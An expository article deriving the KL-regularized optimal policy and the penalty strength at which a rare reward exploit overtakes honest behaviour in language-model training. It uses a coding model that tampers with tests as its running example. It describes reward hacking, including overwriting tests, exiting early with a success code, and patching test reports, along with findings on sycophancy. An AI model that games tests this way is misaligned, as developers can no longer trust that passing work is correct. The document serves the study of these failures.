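# KL-regularized optimal policies and the reward threshold at which an exploit overtakes honest behavior

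## Rewards, exploits and the KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference model, usually the version from which this stage began. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the drift. Some responses score well without doing what the developers wanted. If the reference model rarely produced them, the penalty holds them back, but a large enough advantage in score outweighs it. The size of the advantage needed can be calculated exactly.

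### Policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model's policy is the resulting probability distribution over complete responses to each prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the problem up this way for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and later theory mostly works with whole responses too. A coding agent's response can be very long, since it includes every command the model issues and every file it edits before it stops. The computer produces the outputs of those commands, and they contribute the same factor to a response's probability under any two policies, so they cancel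 when one probability is divided by the other.

The reward is a number attached to a response. It can come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a network so that the difference between its scores for the two summaries predicted the log odds that a person would prefer the first. The network gave each finished summary a single score and did not score the intermediate words. Training against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

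The reward can also come from a program that checks the response. Such a verifiable reward is usually 0 or 1. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for coding agents: a snapshot of a real software repository, a description of a bug, and a hidden set of tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the bug is fixed. The method scales because no human has to judge the responses.

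### Passing the tests without solving the problem

The running example is a coding model that faces one hard problem with one set of tests. It can try to solve the problem, though it will usually fail, or it can tamper with the tests so that they pass no matter what its code does. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so tampering always earns 1.

Tampering here is an exploit, meaning a response or class of responses that earns a high training reward without doing what the developers intended. Honest behavior means responses that attempt the task as intended, including failed attempts. Neither term implies anything about the model's motives. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines cheating in AI evaluations as violating the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent.

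Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built something very close to this example at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained open-weight models on competition programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. A model could end the program with a success code before the tests compared anything, return an object that counts as equal to every other object, or add a configuration file that rewrites the test report to "passed". Passing the tests had a weight of four in the reward, and formatting the reasoning correctly had a weight of one. They filtered the problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than some of those in training, solved only about 5% of them, so honest attempts earned little reward.

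This behavior is usually called reward hacking, and it does not depend on researchers planting loopholes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, describes leading models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, on tasks METR had tried to make robust to cheating. Gui gave models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network and no trace of the later fix. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the repository's history and then across the file system. The sandbox was read-only, so the models could not tamper with it. The searches clustered on the hardest problems and typically began once an honest attempt had stalled. This pattern matters because the analysis below depends on the difference between the exploit's reward and the reward of honest behavior.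 On an easy problem, an honest attempt already earns nearly 1, so tampering adds almost nothing.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how exposed verifiable rewards are to exploits. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls them much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that programmatic checks are objective but narrow, since they score the outcome and ignore how the model reached it. Both points seem right. A test suite does not start giving high scores to gibberish, as a learned reward model can. But an agent that can edit files can often edit the tests too, and if it does, passing them no longer shows that it completed the task correctly.

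*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes runs in which a leaky evaluator supplies the training reward and a strict one, not used in training, audits the same submissions. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the reward comes from exploits.

### KL divergence

To charge a model for drifting, developers need a measure of drift. Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for the policy of the reference model. For each response y, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and average over the responses that the policy in training actually produces:

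KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Log-probabilities are in nats, meaning the logarithms are natural. A difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability.

For a worked case, lump all honest attempts together as one response and all tampering as the other. Suppose the reference model tampers 1% of the time and training has brought the figure up to 50%. The log-ratio for tampering is ln(0.50/0.01) = 3.91. For an honest attempt it is ln(0.50/0.99) = −0.68, which is negative because honest attempts have become less likely than they were. The policy produces each half the time, so

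KL = 0.5 × 3.91 + 0.5 × (−0.68) = 1.61 nats.

Grouping responses into exploits and honest attempts gives the correct KL divergence as long as training doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group. If training also shifts probability among the honest attempts, for example toward the ones that work, the true divergence is larger.

If the policy tampers every time, the average contains only one term, so making a one-in-a-hundred behavior certain produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats. For a one-in-a-million behavior, the divergence is 13.8 nats. That behavior is ten thousand times rarer, but the divergence is only three times as large because it grows with the logarithm of rarity.

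The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. The calculation above gave 1.61 nats for the 50% policy. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead, and inverting the ratio, gives 0.64 nats. The commonly used penalty averages over the policy's own responses, which is convenient because training already generates them.

### The penalized objective

The objective is the average reward minus a charge for the divergence:

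J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from that model. The same objective can be computed per response, where each response receives its reward minus β times its own log-ratio and training maximizes the average. Since the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, programs often apply the penalty token by token and add the reward at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

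The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 over the original model's outputs. They set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so one standard deviation of reward offset the penalty for ten nats of divergence. Ten nats allows a policy to write only things that the original model was 22,000 times less likely to write. For Reddit posts they used 0.03, so one standard deviation offset the penalty for 33 nats. In other experiments they raised β when the divergence rose above a target of 6 or 10 nats and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. Golechha and colleagues compared runs at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

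In the running example, suppose honest attempts succeed one time in twenty, for an average reward of 0.05, and tampering earns 1. The reference model again tampers 1% of the time. Three candidate policies compare as follows.

| How often the policy tampers | Average reward | KL in nats | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reference model) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
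| 50% | 0.53 | 1.61 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.61 | 0.54 | −1.30 |

With the lower KL coefficient, constant tampering scores best of the three policies. With the higher one, the reference model scores best, although its average reward is about a seventeenth of constant tampering's. The optimal policy for each coefficient tampers at a frequency not shown in the table.

### Why developers add the penalty

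The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Korbak and colleagues trace the objective to 2017 work by Natasha Jaques and others, under the name "conservative fine-tuning". The penalty remains the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), although many recent recipes for training with verifiable rewards leave it out.

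One reason for the KL penalty is fluency. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful continuations of stories without the penalty, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reward measured only positive sentiment, and they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A second reason is variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the loss of variety is a separate problem from reward hacking. A penalty on divergence from a varied reference model addresses it directly.

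The other main reason for the penalty is that the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for text roughly like the samples it was trained on. To measure what happens outside that range, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model at different values of β and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human approval fell while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. At a KL of 250, the summaries kept the rough gist of each post but were written in a strange dialect full of phrases like "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp". The penalty therefore also limits exploitation, by keeping the policy near the reference model, where the reward model still works.

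The KL penalty discourages exploits only indirectly, however, because nothing in the formula refers to what the developers intended. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. Their labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The penalty kept the text coherent but did not prevent the explicit content.

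The argument for the penalty changes again when a checking program replaces the reward model, because tests become unreliable when a response tampers with them, not merely when it is unusual. The penalty restrains tampering only to the extent that the reference model rarely tampers. The penalty in nats is the same for a brilliant solution that the reference model writes once in ten thousand attempts as for a piece of tampering that it produces equally rarely.

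An exploit earns more reward than honest behavior, but it is rare under the reference model. Making it common increases the KL divergence, which the objective penalizes at β per nat. The table shows whether the extra reward outweighs this penalty for two values of β and one degree of rarity. Finding how much extra reward is needed in general requires the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, and there is an exact formula for that policy.

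## Why the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the reference model

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a short formula. Take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z = sum over all y of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

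Physicists call the total Z the partition function. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and each prompt has its own. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting, which makes π* the tilted optimum. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use it as their model of reward hacking: they assume that training against any reward produces exactly this policy, and they call the assumption a simplification. (Their β is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so in their formulas a large β means a weak penalty.)

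### Deriving the formula

The proof needs only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, as Dymetman (2026) shows in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Start from the objective, written as one average over the policy's responses:

J(π) = average over y drawn from π of { r(y) − β ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] }

The reward r(y) is the same number as β ln exp(r(y)/β). Writing it that way puts everything inside a single logarithm:

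J(π) = −β × average over y drawn from π of ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator is the numerator of the formula for π*, so it equals Z × π*(y). Since Z is the same for every response, it comes out of the average:

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is β times KL(π ‖ π*), the divergence of the policy from the tilted optimum rather than from the reference model. This divergence cannot be negative, which follows from the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π turns the left side into −KL(π ‖ π*), and the right side is at most zero because the probabilities in π* sum to 1. The divergence is therefore zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is β ln Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out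 the same steps for complete agent runs.

The last equation also implies that any policy π falls short of the best achievable objective by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*), a result *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes as standard. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*).

Calculus gives the same answer and perhaps shows more clearly why it is exponential. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, maximizes the objective using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], equals β ln Z for every response. If one response had a higher net reward than another, shifting a little probability toward it would improve the objective. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so the ratio must grow exponentially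 with the reward to keep the net reward equal.

### A worked example

The coding model from earlier tampers in two ways, which together make up 1% of its responses under the reference model. It overwrites the tests in 0.8% of responses and exits early with a success code in 0.2%. Both earn a reward of 1. The other 99% are honest attempts, which we treat for now as a single response with their average reward of 0.05.

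| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Factor at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.05 | 99% | 1.11 | 93.7% | 1.65 | 0.7% |
| Overwriting the tests | 1 | 0.8% | 7.39 | 5.1% | 22,026 | 79.4% |
| Exiting early | 1 | 0.2% | 7.39 | 1.3% | 22,026 | 19.9% |

At β = 0.5, Z is 0.99 × 1.105 + 0.01 × 7.39 = 1.168, and the optimal value is 0.5 × ln 1.168 = 0.078. The reference model was the best of the three policies compared earlier, but its score of 0.06 is below this optimum. The optimal policy tampers 6.3% of the time, about six times as often as the reference model, so even a penalty strong enough to keep honest behavior more common than tampering does not hold tampering at its original rate.

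At β = 0.1, Z is 221.9 and the optimal value is 0.5402. The optimal policy tampers 99.3% of the time. A policy that always tampers scores 0.5395, so the remaining honest attempts add less than 0.001 to the objective.

The shortfall rule gives the same value for constant tampering as the earlier direct calculation. At β = 0.5, the KL divergence of constant tampering from the optimal policy is ln(1/0.0633) = 2.76 nats. Multiplying by β gives a shortfall of 1.38, and subtracting that from the optimal value of 0.078 gives −1.30.

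Dividing β by five raises the factor for tampering from 7.39 to its fifth power, 22,026. The reference probabilities don't change, so the two optimal policies differ only because of that exponent.

### Very strong and very weak penalties

As β grows, r/β shrinks toward zero for every response, so every factor exp(r/β) approaches 1. The optimal policy then approaches the reference model, and β ln Z approaches the reference model's average reward. In the example, the optimal policy tampers 1.1% of the time when β = 10.

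The optimal policy divides the reference model's odds of a lower-reward response against a top-reward one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. This factor grows without limit as β approaches zero. At β = 0.05, only about one response in 1.8 million is honest. The two kinds of tampering earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at the reference model's four to one however small β becomes.

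This limit differs from setting β = 0, where every mixture of the two kinds of tampering earns a reward of 1 and there is no unique best policy. A tiny penalty breaks the tie in favor of the mixture closest to the reference model. So when several exploits have the same reward, the reference model determines which of them a lightly penalized optimal policy uses.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical physics it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with negative reward as the energy and β as the temperature. The largest achievable value of average reward minus β times KL is β ln Z, a result called the Gibbs variational principle. Probability theorists know a general version as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper.

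Control theorists reached the same result from a different problem. Todorov (2009) considered a system that follows "passive dynamics" when uncontrolled. The controller chooses new transition probabilities and incurs a cost for the states it visits, plus a cost equal to the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. With the reference model as the passive dynamics and reward as negative cost, this is the objective of penalized training. Dymetman's history credits Hilbert Kappen with related results, reached independently through path integrals in 2005, and Brian Ziebart with the special case of a uniform reference. Fan also names relative entropy policy search, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update may move the policy. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) derives risk-sensitive and robust control from the same identity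 by tilting the environment's probabilities instead of the policy's.

According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results independently. Their work led to direct preference optimization (DPO), a well-known method that Rafailov and others published in 2023. DPO solves the optimal-policy formula for the reward, giving r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the Z term, so developers can train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

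### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a Bayesian update. Bayesian inference multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gives to the evidence, and then normalizes. In their interpretation, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the tilted optimum is the posterior.

We can treat exp(r/β) as a probability by using a device from *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018). A yes-or-no variable marks a response as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), and the posterior is the distribution of responses given that the mark is yes. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, no reward may be positive. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward meets this condition without changing the posterior, since it multiplies all the weights by the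 same constant, which cancels against Z.

Filtering the reference model's responses can produce exactly the same tilted optimum. The filter keeps each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. In the example at β = 0.1, it keeps every case of tampering and about one honest attempt in 13,400. On average, it keeps one response in 99. All the tampering in the optimum was already in the reference model's output, and its share rises because the filter removes nearly everything else.

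On this reading, training can go wrong either because developers specify a bad target or because the training algorithm fails to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues stress that the choice of target does not depend on the method used to approximate it. If the optimal policy tampers 99% of the time, the target is bad, and a better optimizer would only reach it more reliably.

The word "posterior" can also mislead. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show that weighting actions by their exponentiated expected reward generally gives a distribution with no close relation to the probability, given what an agent has observed, that each action is best. In their example, one action pays 1, another either always pays +2 or always pays −2, with equal probability, and many others pay slightly less than 1. An agent that will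 play many rounds should try the uncertain action once to learn its payoff. But the weights depend only on expected reward, which is zero for that action, and not on the value of learning its payoff, so the policy will almost never choose it among so many that pay nearly 1.

Likewise, tampering's 99% share in the optimum is not a 99% probability that the developers want it. The "evidence" is the reward score divided by β, a constant the developers picked, so halving β doubles the score's weight in the exponent without adding any information about what they want. Fan more accurately calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

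Commenters on the blog version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* disagreed about whether the posterior is the right target. One objected that the best action is not random. In this commenter's view, a model should give whichever answer looks best, developers who want variety should reward it, and staying close to web text is a hack. Another replied that people may never be able to give good feedback on hard questions. In that case, staying close to existing data protects against bad feedback and lets developers interpret the trained model as the original predictor given some condition.

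That reply is mathematically correct, but it offers less protection against exploits than it may seem to. Conditioning the coding model on a high reward yields what the reference model would have written given that the tests passed, and tampering is one way to make tests pass.

### What the formula requires

The optimal policy can only use responses to which the reference model gives some probability. A policy that uses any other response has an infinite KL divergence and an objective of minus infinity, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. The exponential tilt also gives such responses zero probability, because it multiplies their reference probability of zero by a factor. Todorov's (2014) lecture notes, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, explicitly forbid the controller from using a transition that the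 passive dynamics never make. Language models rarely rule out a response this way, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every token a positive number. True zeros arise mainly when the sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens, so the KL penalty discourages exploits without ruling them out.

Z also has to be finite. It always is when the number of possible responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit, as a 0-or-1 verifiable reward does. If Z is infinite, the objective has no upper limit and no best policy exists. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* adds that when Z is finite, the objective's upper limit is β ln Z, but the tilted policy is only guaranteed to reach it if its own average reward is also finite.

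The formula also assumes one reward for each whole response, so early tokens earn nothing on their own. The optimal probability of a next token is proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q/β), where Q summarizes the rewards of the possible continuations. For a fixed reward r at the end of the text, Q is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations after that token. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the general multi-step version.

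Suppose that 2% of the coding model's reference responses begin by opening the test file and that half of those go on to tamper with it. At β = 0.1, the average tilt factor is about 11,000 for responses that open the file first and 1.65 for all others. The optimal policy therefore begins by opening the test file 99.3% of the time, although opening it earns no reward and is often innocent. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) study a related case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability. They prove that adjusting each token separately cannot in general reproduce the tilt over whole responses, because the right adjustment depends on how the response might end.

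Randomness outside the model needs separate treatment. Suppose unreliable tests passed any honest attempt one time in twenty, by luck. Conditioning complete runs on a high reward would then select the lucky ones, as if the model could influence its luck. Levine shows that this produces an optimistic, risk-seeking policy, and corrects it by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and changing only the policy. With the correction, an honest attempt is valued at its average reward of 0.05, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 tampers 99.3% of the time. Without it, the calculation gives 17% tampering and 83% honest attempts that happen to pass, a mixture that no policy can produce.

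That second calculation is correct, however, if passing depends only on the code the model writes. Honest attempts that pass then earn 1 and receive the same factor as tampering, but they are about five times as common under the reference model, at 4.95% against 1%. An unrestricted policy can single out these passing attempts, and at β = 0.1 the tilted optimum consists of 83% working solutions and 17% tampering.

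The last condition is that some setting of the network's weights represents the tilted optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to express that distribution. In that case, the derivation still implies that the best available policy is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), but other training methods may reach a different policy. Fan shows that supervised training on the reference model's responses, each weighted by exp(r/β), aims at the same optimum but minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π).

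Treating all honest attempts as one response with reward 0.05 is a restriction of this kind, because the policy can change how often honest attempts occur but cannot make them better. The restriction suits a model that learns to tamper much more easily than it learns to solve hard problems. With the same reward, penalty and reference model, the best policy at β = 0.1 tampers 99% of the time under the restriction and 17% of the time without it.

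## When a rare exploit overtakes honest behavior

Computing a probability in the tilted optimum requires Z, which sums over every response the model could write. Comparing two probabilities does not, because Z appears in both and cancels in their ratio:

π*(exploit) / π*(honest) = [π_ref(exploit) / π_ref(honest)] × exp(Δ/β)

Here Δ is the reward advantage, the exploit's training reward minus that of honest behavior. Write L for the exploit's log-improbability, which is the natural log of the odds against it under the reference model. For a rare exploit, L is nearly minus the log of its probability. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

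log-odds of the exploit = Δ/β − L

The exploit and honest behavior are equally likely when Δ/β = L, which is the dominance threshold. Solving for the KL coefficient gives the break-even value, β = Δ/L. The exploit is more likely than honest behavior at any smaller β and less likely at any larger β.

In the running example, tampering earns a reward of 1 and makes up 1% of the reference model's responses. Honest attempts, still treated as one response, earn 0.05. So Δ is 0.95, L is ln 99 = 4.60, and the break-even β is 0.207. The two coefficients used so far fall on either side of this value. At β = 0.5 the log-odds of tampering are 1.9 − 4.6 = −2.7, which gives the 6.3% tampering rate found earlier. At β = 0.1 they are 9.5 − 4.6 = 4.9, which gives the 99.3% rate. The threshold ratio x = βL/Δ is β divided by its break-even value, and the exploit dominates whenever x is below 1. Here x is 2.4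 at β = 0.5 and 0.48 at β = 0.1.

The threshold can also be understood through the KL penalty. If a policy produces the exploit and honest behavior equally often, the exploit's log-ratio to the reference model is L nats larger than that of honest behavior, so its penalty is βL larger. At the break-even β, this extra penalty equals the exploit's reward advantage.

Several papers derive the same ratio for different purposes. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use it to explain why trained models give less varied answers. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), Li and Liu use it to ask when training merely makes an existing ability more common. The rare, high-reward response in both papers is usually a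 welcome one, but the same arithmetic applies when it is an exploit.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the ratio to reward hacking in image generators. One of the paper's rewards came from a program that reads the text in an image, and training on it produced noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds. The paper considers two images that the reference model is equally likely to produce. L is zero for this pair, so if the reward scores the worse image higher, the tilted optimum makes that image more likely at every β.

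### Break-even values

The table gives the break-even β for an exploit with a reward advantage of 1, which is the most that a 0-or-1 reward allows.

| Exploit's reference probability | L in nats | Break-even β | Average number of reference responses per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 0.218 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.072 | 1 million |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 0.010 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Because L is a logarithm, the ten-thousandfold drop in probability from the first row to the second lowers the break-even β only by a factor of three. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used coefficient. At that value, with Δ = 1, an exploit overtakes honest behavior unless L exceeds 1,000 nats, which means a reference probability under one in 10⁴³⁴. How improbable real exploits are has to be measured. The optimum can also be far from anything a training run would find, since no run could sample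 enough responses to come across the exploit in the last row by chance.

The break-even β is proportional to Δ, so it is ten times smaller when honest attempts earn 0.9 than when they earn 0. Developers normally use one coefficient for all prompts, so the exploit can dominate on some problems and not on others. At β = 0.1, tampering with a reference probability of 1% needs a reward advantage of 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 to dominate. It therefore dominates only on harder problems, where honest attempts earn less than 0.54 on average.

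Well above the break-even β, the tilted optimum barely differs from the reference model. *SAGE* (2026) proves a bound on this difference for tasks that give reward only at the end. If the reference model earns any reward with probability p, and the reward is never more than R, then the probability of any class of responses differs between the two models by at most (exp(R/β) − 1) × p. With R = 1, p = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the bound is 6.4 percentage points. If only tampering is rewarded, its share rises by 5.9 points, from 1% to 6.9%, so the bound is fairly tight here. At β = 0.1 the bound is 220, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. The bound stops being informative at roughly the dominance threshold, because for a rare exploit it is close to exp(R/β − L).

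*SAGE* is about long reasoning problems, where this is bad news: a strong penalty leaves a model that rarely succeeds still rarely succeeding.

### A simulated flip

GX-Chen and colleagues show that any two responses have equal probability under the optimal policy when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their reference log-probabilities, or Δ = βL in the notation used here. A simulation illustrates this condition with a policy that is a list of 100 options, each with its own adjustable probability, rather than a neural network. The reward has two peaks. One has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, or a probability of about 1.7%. The other has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, or about 0.26%.

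With Δ = 0.25 and L = 1.90, the condition predicts that the optimum switches from the common option to the rarer, higher-reward one as β falls below about 0.132. GX-Chen and colleagues trained separate policies at several values of β, each with 3,000 steps of gradient ascent on the penalized objective. The trained policy favored the common option at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. According to the formula, the rarer option should be 0.79 times as likely as the common one at β = 0.15 and 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10.

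The formula is a theorem, so the simulation tests whether ordinary gradient training reaches the optimum. In this case it did. The policies began with all 100 options equally likely, so the preference for the common option at β = 0.15 came from the penalty, not the starting point. But the test was easy, because every option came up often enough at the start for the policy to learn its reward, and the rarer peak was only 6.7 times less likely than the other under the reference distribution. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model would reach an optimum dominated by a one-in-a-million exploit.

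GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that β controls whether the policy favors rare, high-reward responses or common, lower-reward ones. They want the policy to produce both, so they change the reward.

Some training recipes also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. At the optimum given in the paper's appendix for this case, the log-odds between two responses are (Δ − βL)/(β + η), where η is the bonus coefficient. The bonus shrinks the log-odds toward zero on both sides of the threshold, but for two single responses it does not change the break-even β.

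### Classes of responses

Honest behavior always covers many different outputs, and an exploit usually does too, so L has to compare the total probabilities of the two classes. Any one long honest answer is very improbable. If the reference model spread its honest attempts evenly over a thousand different programs, each would have a probability of about 0.1%. The most common way of overwriting the tests, at 0.8%, would be more likely than any one of those programs, even though honest attempts as a whole would be 99 times as likely as tampering.

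Rewards also vary within a class. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all the responses in a class gives

weight of a class = its reference probability × its average of exp(r/β)

where the average runs over the reference model's responses in that class. Call the average m_E for exploits and m_H for honest behavior. The log-odds become ln(m_E/m_H) − L, and the exploit dominates when m_E/m_H is greater than the reference odds against it.

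If every response in a class earns the same reward, this reduces to the earlier formula. Otherwise, each class has an effective reward of β ln m, the same log-average used for the value of a first token in the previous section. The effective reward is never below the class's mean reward. It is close to the mean when the penalty is strong, and it approaches the highest reward in the class as β approaches zero. The effective advantage therefore depends on β, and the mean rewards alone do not determine which class wins.

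*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) constructs a case where this reverses the outcome. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient; the numbers here use the coefficient.) In a version for the coding model, tampering defeats the visible tests and always earns a reward of 1. The model can't tamper with a second set of tests, and a solution that passes both sets earns 2. Honest attempts pass both sets 5% of the time and otherwise earn nothing, so their mean reward is 0.1.

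Tampering has a much higher mean reward than honest behavior, but it doesn't overtake honest behavior at any β. As β decreases from a very large value, tampering's share rises from 1% to a peak of 2.3% near β = 0.68, then falls back to 1% at β = 0.34. Below that, the tilted optimum tampers less than the reference model does, because the few honest attempts worth 2 points dominate the average of exp(r/β).

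The reversal can also favor the exploit. An exploit that usually fails can have a low mean reward and still dominate the optimal policy at small β if it occasionally earns far more than any honest response. A learned reward model with a few badly wrong scores could create this situation, and an audit that compared average scores would miss it.

### What a slight tilt does first

An exploit can gain from training without ever becoming more common than honest behavior. For this weaker effect, Shapira and colleagues have an exact condition. Let g be 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, and let p be the exploit's reference probability. The change in its share between the reference model and the tilted optimum is

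change in share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m_E − m_H) / Z

The covariance is taken over the reference model's responses and measures whether exploits tend to have larger tilt factors. Since p(1 − p) and Z are positive, the exploit's share rises exactly when m_E is larger than m_H. But to overtake honest behavior, an exploit that makes up 1% of the reference model's responses must have an m_E more than 99 times m_H.

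When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the exploit's share changes by approximately Cov(g, r)/β. This equals p(1 − p)/β times the mean reward of exploits minus the mean reward of honest responses, so the share rises if exploits earn more on average. In the running example at β = 10, the increase is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.95 / 10, or about 0.09 percentage points, consistent with the 1.1% share calculated earlier. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the share of a very rare exploit grows very little at first in absolute terms, however large its reward advantage.

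Shapira and colleagues use the condition to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and either added a hint suggesting a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. A slight tilt toward those rewards would make the model more sycophantic on these prompts and less so on the rest.

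They then checked the predicted direction with a different form of optimization, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean score and fell on the others. This is decent evidence that the mean gap predicts direction. It does not test the exponential formula, because best-of-N weights each response by its rank and ignores the size of the reward difference. It also does not locate a threshold, because the researchers instructed the model to produce equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses, so the comparison of scores contains no information about L.

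### When the reward is 0 or 1

Lumping honest attempts together hides the ones that pass, which earn as much as tampering does. To separate them from the failures, let the reference model make honest attempts with probability h, let a fraction s of those pass, and let it use an exploit that always passes with probability e = 1 − h. Responses that pass have a tilt factor of exp(1/β), and the rest have a factor of 1. The odds of the exploit against all honest behavior are

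e × exp(1/β) / [h(1 − s) + hs × exp(1/β)]

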